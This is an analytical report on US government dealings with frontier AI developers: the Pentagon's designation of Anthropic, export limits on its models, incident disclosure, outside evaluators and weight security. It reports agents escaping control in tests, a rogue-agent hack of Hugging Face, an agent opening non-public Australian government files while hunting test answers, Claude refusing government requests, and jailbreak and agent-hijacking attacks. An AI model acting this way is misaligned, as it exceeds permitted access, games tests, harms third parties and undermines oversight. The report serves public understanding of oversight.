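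She rejected one of Anthropic's broader arguments, that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products. The agencies had acted unlawfully because they were carrying out a reprisal. A president with a better reason could probably give the same order.

The D.C. Circuit considered the broader 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. On their reading, Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority noted that Claude had already refused requests from government users. The only such episode Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,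 which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Katsas and Rao also disagreed with Lin about motive. They found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Officials had tolerated the company's safety advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits on AI. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear the company's objections later, and that it could make a "clean break" without reviewing each system that used Claude.

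Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it in the statute do. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor with lawful restrictions would have to give in to the Pentagon or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two statutes are worded differently, so the courts could reach different results without contradicting each other. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin has the better direct evidence, since she relied on officials' explanations at the time. The majority's best point is that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Both could be partly right. Anthropic would have lost its contract for refusing in any case, while the publicity probably explains why the government tried to cut it off from so many other customers.

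The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply far beyond this dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that it could cover standard commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could in principle designate any of these developers. Changing suppliers doesn't resolve the worry about hidden behaviour either, because the tests the Pentagon runs before using any supplier's model can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

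On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, three cases are limited evidence, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

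### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI had also won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. All three eventually accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" term, though they differed in what else they asked for.

OpenAI announced its deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The wording it published relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance. OpenAI also kept a "safety layer" of technical safeguards around the model. Amodei told his staff this was "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't test how the safeguards work on classified systems.

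xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work in February, without asking publicly for similar assurances. Google reportedly followed in April. Its contract is said to state that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, while giving Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

On paper, OpenAI and Google share many of Anthropic's concerns, but they differ from Anthropic over who decides when a use is lawful but the developer objects. Anthropic wanted to keep that decision for two kinds of use, while its competitors mostly left it to the government.

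The Pentagon therefore got much of what it wanted through competition, without having to compel Anthropic. A government that needs only one willing supplier can usually find one, since a developer that refuses a contract leaves it open to a rival. But employees may still object when their company's leaders agree to supply the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

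The government also could not easily do without Anthropic's best work. In April the company offered agencies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it weeks after the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin's injunction had suspended the order by then, so the agencies were free to use the model, but their interest in it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was an intolerable security risk.

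### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Fable passes questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring government permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026), the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

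The department acted after Amazon warned that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards, and so reach abilities close to those of Mythos. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud providers. According to later reports, other companies raised similar concerns. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had comparable weaknesses.

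The letter restricted only foreigners' use of the models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers. It later told investors in its S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, that it did so to be sure it complied. An AI company can block users in particular countries, but it can't easily tell which of its users in the United States are foreign citizens. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, and Anthropic may know nothing about them. Guessing users' citizenship would have been risky, because wilful breaches of export law can lead to prison.

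The government eased the restrictions in steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

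Anthropic might have had a good case in court, because the department's older guidance did not count remote use of software as an export. It remains untested whether a letter can override that guidance for an AI model. But the limits on court review of export decisions would have made it harder for the company to win, and even a successful lawsuit might have taken months. A frontier model can lose much of its lead over competitors in that time, so Anthropic had a strong reason to negotiate.

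### Lost contracts and a stopped product

The Pentagon had little financial leverage over Anthropic as a customer. Its agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, which was $35 billion according to a close reading of the S-1 in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The share was higher when the dispute began, at about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Sales to other agencies would add something, but Anthropic earned nearly all its money outside government, and its rapid growth made the Pentagon's business less important each month.

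The designation threatened to do more damage by driving away other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction kept most of the measures from taking full effect, so the estimate was never fully tested. Anthropic still raised money at a valuation of $965 billion during the dispute.

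The export letter barred Anthropic from offering a model, so the company could not make up for the loss by finding other buyers, as it could after losing a customer. Anthropic also had to act on the letter immediately, whereas the designation gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude and left Anthropic free to serve other customers while it sued.

The Commerce Department might not have been able to win the Pentagon's argument by using export controls. Anthropic's reported promises in June dealt with security, which it already had reasons to improve, and did not change its limits on surveillance or weapons. If officials had demanded that it drop those limits in return for lifting export controls, the company could have brought another retaliation claim, since limits on ordinary court review don't generally rule out constitutional claims. A shutdown is also hard for the government to maintain.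 American businesses lost access to both models, as did organisations that had been using Mythos to defend critical infrastructure, and this gave Washington a reason to settle quickly.

A government can thus stop a frontier model much more easily than it can make a developer supply one on the government's terms. The power to stop a model can help secure AI development, for example by delaying a release until the developer fixes a weakness. It is less useful for directing the work, unless the developer believes officials will block its products until it agrees to other demands. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that similar restrictions could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

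Other developers had reason to take the threat seriously. Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with a preview for partners that the administration had approved, but said that this kind of government control over access should not become the long-term default.

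## Commercial secrecy and what governments can find out

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it acted on a warning from Amazon. A government that depends on such warnings is poorly placed to run an AGI programme. To direct a developer or protect its models, officials need to know what it is training, how much compute it has and what its unreleased models can do. Otherwise they may order a company to build something it already has, or to stop a training run that has ended.

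Companies can mostly decide whether to share this information with the federal government. No general federal rule has replaced the reporting requirements in President Biden's revoked 2023 executive order.

### What developers keep private, and why

Developers guard their training methods most closely, because a competitor that learned them could skip months of expensive experiments. American law encourages this secrecy by protecting a trade secret only if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Some of this secrecy also helps the government, because it makes it harder for foreign spies to steal the methods.

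Competition also explains why companies say little about unreleased models. Customers may delay buying if they know a better model is coming, and competitors can time their releases to match. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) noted in November that OpenAI had still not said exactly which models took part in July's attack on Hugging Face. The company had named GPT-5.6 and mentioned an "even more capable pre-release model".

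Outsiders know even less about how developers use models internally. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on private tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey. Anthropic published only summaries of this evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seen some of the evidence. This may be the most important gap for a state programme, because a company whose models do much of its research could pull well ahead of its competitors without releasing anything, and officials who watched only product launches would find out late.

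Compute plans are sensitive because they suggest when the next model will arrive and how badly the company needs its suppliers. They can also move the share price of a company that has sold shares to the public, as Anthropic now has.

Incidents carry legal risk, which may discourage developers from disclosing them. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI itself told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. Bonta used the figure in his public statement. He wants $2,500 for each violation, a small sum for OpenAI, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a more serious loss. OpenAI replied, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,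 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims, but lawyers at other companies will have noticed that a number OpenAI volunteered now appears in a complaint against it. American aviation regulators address this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, but AI developers have no comparable protection.

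### Testing agreements with Washington and London

Governments have several ways to learn what developers would otherwise keep to themselves, but only some of them are compulsory.

| Channel | What the developer discloses | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements (voluntary) | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced | Mostly before release | Government testers |
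| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Models that may pass a secret threshold for cyber ability | Up to 30 days before the first outside partners get them | National Security Agency |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, serious incidents, risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Attorney general, through the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans and serious incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
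| EU AI Act | Large training runs, serious incidents, documents on request | Large runs within two weeks | European Commission |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Internal records and models, as agreed | During the evaluators' stay | The evaluators |

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the federal testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the five. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that it could test in classified settings.

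These tests can find flaws that a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's experts got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version, finding two new security flaws. The flaws looked useless at first because of OpenAI's other protections, but the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack then worked about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute has a similar voluntary agreement with OpenAI and has tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

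A developer can withdraw from a voluntary testing agreement, and a bad result does not oblige it to delay a release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. The same article says CAISI lost a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Officials who understand frontier models have often worked for a developer, so a government that distrusts such people will struggle to understand the models it tests.

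Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, added a separate process run by the National Security Agency, whose director sets a classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it or say when testing would begin. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test itself secret makes some sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, but it is harder to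 see why the basic procedure should be secret.

### State laws and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new model. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Brookings. Every three months, developers must send the state's emergency services office an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. California therefore has a right to information that no federal agency can routinely demand, but the company writes the assessment and the law doesn't require an outside audit of it.

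The definition of an incident is also narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and still fell outside the law. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

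Employees could fill some of these gaps by going to the authorities. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections shortly before passing it. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem in other work has to rely on general whistleblower law.

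New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, but it starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, so federal officials could learn about a dangerous model from a state emergency office or not learn about it at all.

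The European Union has the strongest formal powers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, request source code and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The rules apply to models offered in the EU, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Even so, the Commission has a clearer legal right than the US government to question an American developer about its models. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so the US government can't count on learning them from it.

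### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access to the company as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Both later signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that includes outside assessment. The companies then had to decide what an outsider could read and publish.

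By mid-October, six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had desks and company computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

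OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms at length and concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company. It can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
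- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses after training, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

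None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers this an evaluator's main job. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the terms largely agrees with thezvi's. The agreements still improve on earlier practice. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what the evaluator published, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post.

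A company can influence an evaluator even without restrictions in a contract. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it needed good relations with companies. METR had also let companies drop out of the exercise without public mention. Money can create similar pressure. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead another evaluation, and Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group.

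Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals give other employees a reason to say less.

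The evaluators write for the companies and the public, so officials will presumably read the same redacted reports as the public. Those reports may be enough to judge whether a developer is careful, but a defence ministry won't learn from them what the developer could soon build for it.

### The Australian disclosure delay

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for health insurance statistics while looking for answers to a question in an internal test. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident that the Australian government later released.

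| Period, Australian time | Days | What held up the information |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not noticed the incident |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI had emailed the agency, but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it earlier, so the company knew about it for at least 29 days without reporting it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting it. He said the company had learned that it was better to report with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

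A legal deadline would probably have shortened this part of the delay. If California's 15-day rule had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's rule might have required a report by 15 August. But OpenAI said it was still "validating and investigating the facts" in those weeks (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). A company could argue that it had not yet determined that an incident had occurred, so a slow investigation could legally delay the report.

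A reporting deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed what the agent had done. The record was among billions of test and training runs, and the company found it only when it searched them after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during training. Kwon said this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A rule requiring such monitoring would have saved more time than a reporting deadline.

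The government itself caused the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year, did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

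### Secrecy between developers

Developers hide the same information from one another, so several companies may pay for the same failed experiment or overlook the same danger. They cooperate when they can do so without revealing much. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but did not share training methods. VentureBeat reported Anthropic as saying that no single research team could explore every useful test. OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of its own records for similar behaviour.

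Pooling research would require companies to disclose much more. In a forced merger, each company would have to show its methods to competitors, the people most able to use them against it, and they would still know those methods after the project ended. The company with the best methods would lose the most, so it would have the strongest reason to hold something back. Officials who didn't already know the methods would find it hard to tell whether anything was missing.

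The government could pay companies for what they reveal, but it would have to price their secrets before seeing them. The Manhattan Project largely avoided this problem. DuPont, which had no commercial plutonium business to protect, built the plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government kept the patents.

### Whether access is the easy part

Some of this evidence suggests that governments need skilled staff more than they need access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", even with an employee's access. He pointed out that banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they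 gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search roughly 50 petabytes of data for incidents. An agency that received a full copy of those records would need similar computing power. It would also need people who understood the records, and such people are hard to hire on government salaries.

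Access has not been easy to get. Altman promised it within a day, but OpenAI took two months to agree to a narrower form of it. More staff in Canberra would not have helped during the first 83 days of the Australian delay, because the government had nothing to investigate. Kwon accepted that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that a small expert team can find serious flaws once a company gives it access.

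Governments may be able to borrow the staff they lack. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments of frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. That could work for testing a particular model, but continuous oversight of several companies would take far more people and computing power. For that kind of oversight, the shortage of staff is probably as serious as the lack of access.

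Directing development would also require information that American officials have no regular way to obtain. Federal testers see the models that companies offer them, and state laws deal mainly with safety plans, risks and incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force, a White House task force, warned developers in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force plans a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems, though it discussed no new rules at its first official meeting. Such a system might have alerted Washington sooner to a case like Australia's, but officials would still have to ask the companies what they intend to train next.

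## Protecting model weights and research inside commercial firms

A company can keep its work secret from officials and still lose it to foreign spies. Protecting frontier AI from the most capable states would change how a developer does research, whom it employs and how it sells its models. Most of these changes take time or money, and a company racing its competitors has little of either to spare.

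### Weights, training methods and outputs

A foreign government that wanted an American model could steal its weights, learn how the developer trained it, or train an imitation on its answers, and the developer needs a different defence against each.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without paying to train a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. A thief could also remove the safeguards. But weights are easier to defend because they fill terabytes of storage and few employees ever need to read the whole file. A company can keep a small number of copies on guarded servers, let staff use the model only through software that doesn't release the weights, and watch for large transfers.

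Training methods are much harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable methods take only a few sentences to explain, and experts at the workshop behind the study said one could leak through a casual conversation at a party. The main defence is to divide up the research so that each person knows only what their job requires.

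Methods may also be worth more than weights in the long run, because a thief can apply them to every later model. The thief still needs chips, data and good engineers. China has the engineers but not enough advanced chips, so it would gain most from methods that save computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing a year's research would be worth nearly as much as tripling the number of chips.

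Guarding the servers does not stop a customer from collecting a model's answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation, because the developer itself sends out the answers. The developer can check who its customers are, limit how much each may ask and look for suspicious patterns of use, but these measures will also turn away some honest customers. Distillation transfers only selected skills, so it is less valuable than stealing the weights.

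### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should usually stop, and lists the minimum measures RAND thought each level would require.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
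| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access to weights, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections built into hardware, vetting of investors |
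| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

SL4 and SL5 are both meant to stop attacks by states, but SL5 assumes a much greater effort by the attacker. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. SL5 is for the few targets that such a state wants most, and a model close to AGI would presumably be one of them.

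At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. Guards inspect equipment regularly, and even authorised staff may not carry large amounts of data out of the room. The company writes its own software and makes its own hardware, or buys from an extremely reliable supplier. It also provides personal protection for executives and key staff. RAND calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3, because a top state attacker will probably defeat several of them.

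RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company could protect them only by cutting the number to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. SL5 is therefore an informed estimate of what strong security would take, and no real attack has tested it.

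In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a detailed standard for the top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Two months later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described defending weights against the strongest adversaries as one of the hardest problems in the field.

### How secure developers are now

Developers don't publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Some publish safety frameworks, which set out the protection they intend to give models with dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies and lists the security of model weights as a common element. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

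The published commitments mostly do not cover attacks by the strongest states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied to its most capable models. The standard covered criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic to steal from it. The company expected to need protection against such states later, particularly if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically.

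Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels from SL2 to SL4, with the highest for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. ailabwatch, a newsletter that scrutinises developers' safety plans, objects that these are only recommendations, with no details and no way to hold the company to them.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai, 2026) puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. That estimate may be too high, because under RAND's SL3 benchmark suppliers' security should match the company's own, and two incidents at Anthropic began with outside companies. In April, according to the same newsletter, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. In October, testers looking for weaknesses got into Anthropic's Slack, its workplace messaging service, through flaws in other companies'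 products, according to *AI #192* by thezvi.

These incidents don't show that anyone could have taken the weights, because using a model is different from having a copy, and a messaging service doesn't store one. But researchers discuss their work in messages, so the Slack breach is more worrying for training methods. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and took private information about its technology. A company might therefore protect its weights quite well while outsiders still learn much of what it knows about making the next model.

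### What stronger security costs a company

AI researchers work quickly by sharing results and fixing failed experiments as soon as they notice them. On an isolated network, they could not plug in an outside device to repair even an urgent fault. Protecting their methods would slow them further. At the top security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to need shielded, separate facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A team that can't hear about another team's result can't build on that result and may repeat the work. A company would find such delays hard to accept when, as thezvi noted in October, Google announced its next frontier model only two weeks after the last.

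Selling access to a model makes its weights harder to isolate. A model with millions of users has to run on many machines, usually in several data centres, each of which needs its own copy of the weights. Some of these data centres belong to cloud providers, and some are abroad. RAND exempted the copies that serve customers from complete isolation, and recommended developing special hardware so that a protected model could still respond to customers.

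RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later proposed a purpose-built facility for this. It would divide the system into separate parts and use one-way data links. The design accepts limited connectivity and fixed software in exchange for security. These limits could suit a government department with a few thousand users, but a company that constantly improves its products to keep customers would give up much more.

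The company would also pay for security that mainly benefits others. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it only to plan military operations, the developer might lose no customers, while the United States could lose much of its lead. The company has a much stronger reason to stop a thief who would sell the model in competition with it. Its owners can also see when security slows research, but they will probably never know which thefts it prevented.

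A developer that paid for SL5 alone could fall behind a less careful American competitor. The government could remove that disadvantage by imposing the same standard on every company. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and research on AI, argued in December 2026 that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a law would not slow foreign developers, so the companies would still have reason to oppose it.

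Money and rules would not be enough, because companies can't buy everything they need. An intelligence agency knows more than any company about how foreign spies work, and it can check a job applicant against secret files. RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5, the top level, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same point about SL4. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo helped develop RAND's levels, so he knows the difficulties well but also has a stake in the framework.

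Government help against spies depends on trust. The Pentagon has called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes the Pentagon an awkward partner in defending the company. Oversight can also conflict with security, because each outside evaluator is another person who knows something worth stealing. Anthropic limits this risk by not showing METR's staff the design of its models.

Even companies willing to meet SL5 would need time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. If the government waits until AGI looks close to demand SL5, the companies won't reach it in time.

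### Theft of weights and secrets

No one had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. RAND did count one, arguably two, leaks of leading models, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had shared those models with selected outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence about foreign espionage.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about. Victims often take years to notice such intrusions. But the lack of confirmed thefts isn't evidence that thefts have happened either, since there would also be none to confirm if nobody had stolen anything.

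In December 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that it "seems entirely possible" that China "can and is stealing model weights" from American companies. It gave no evidence, and the claim is unproven. The wording also conflates the ability to steal weights with actual theft. RAND's security levels and the companies' own frameworks make it plausible that China could take weights, but they don't show that it has.

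Jacob Coxon, who researched model training at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, said in an interview that he was 90% sure China had spies in both companies. Antena 3's Romanian report on the interview, *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, also quoted Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, who called the statement "really irresponsible". Coxon knows how easily a colleague could take research out of the building, but he did not identify a case of spying. *America's Superintelligence Project* also gave only a likelihood when it said that foreign spies had almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories.

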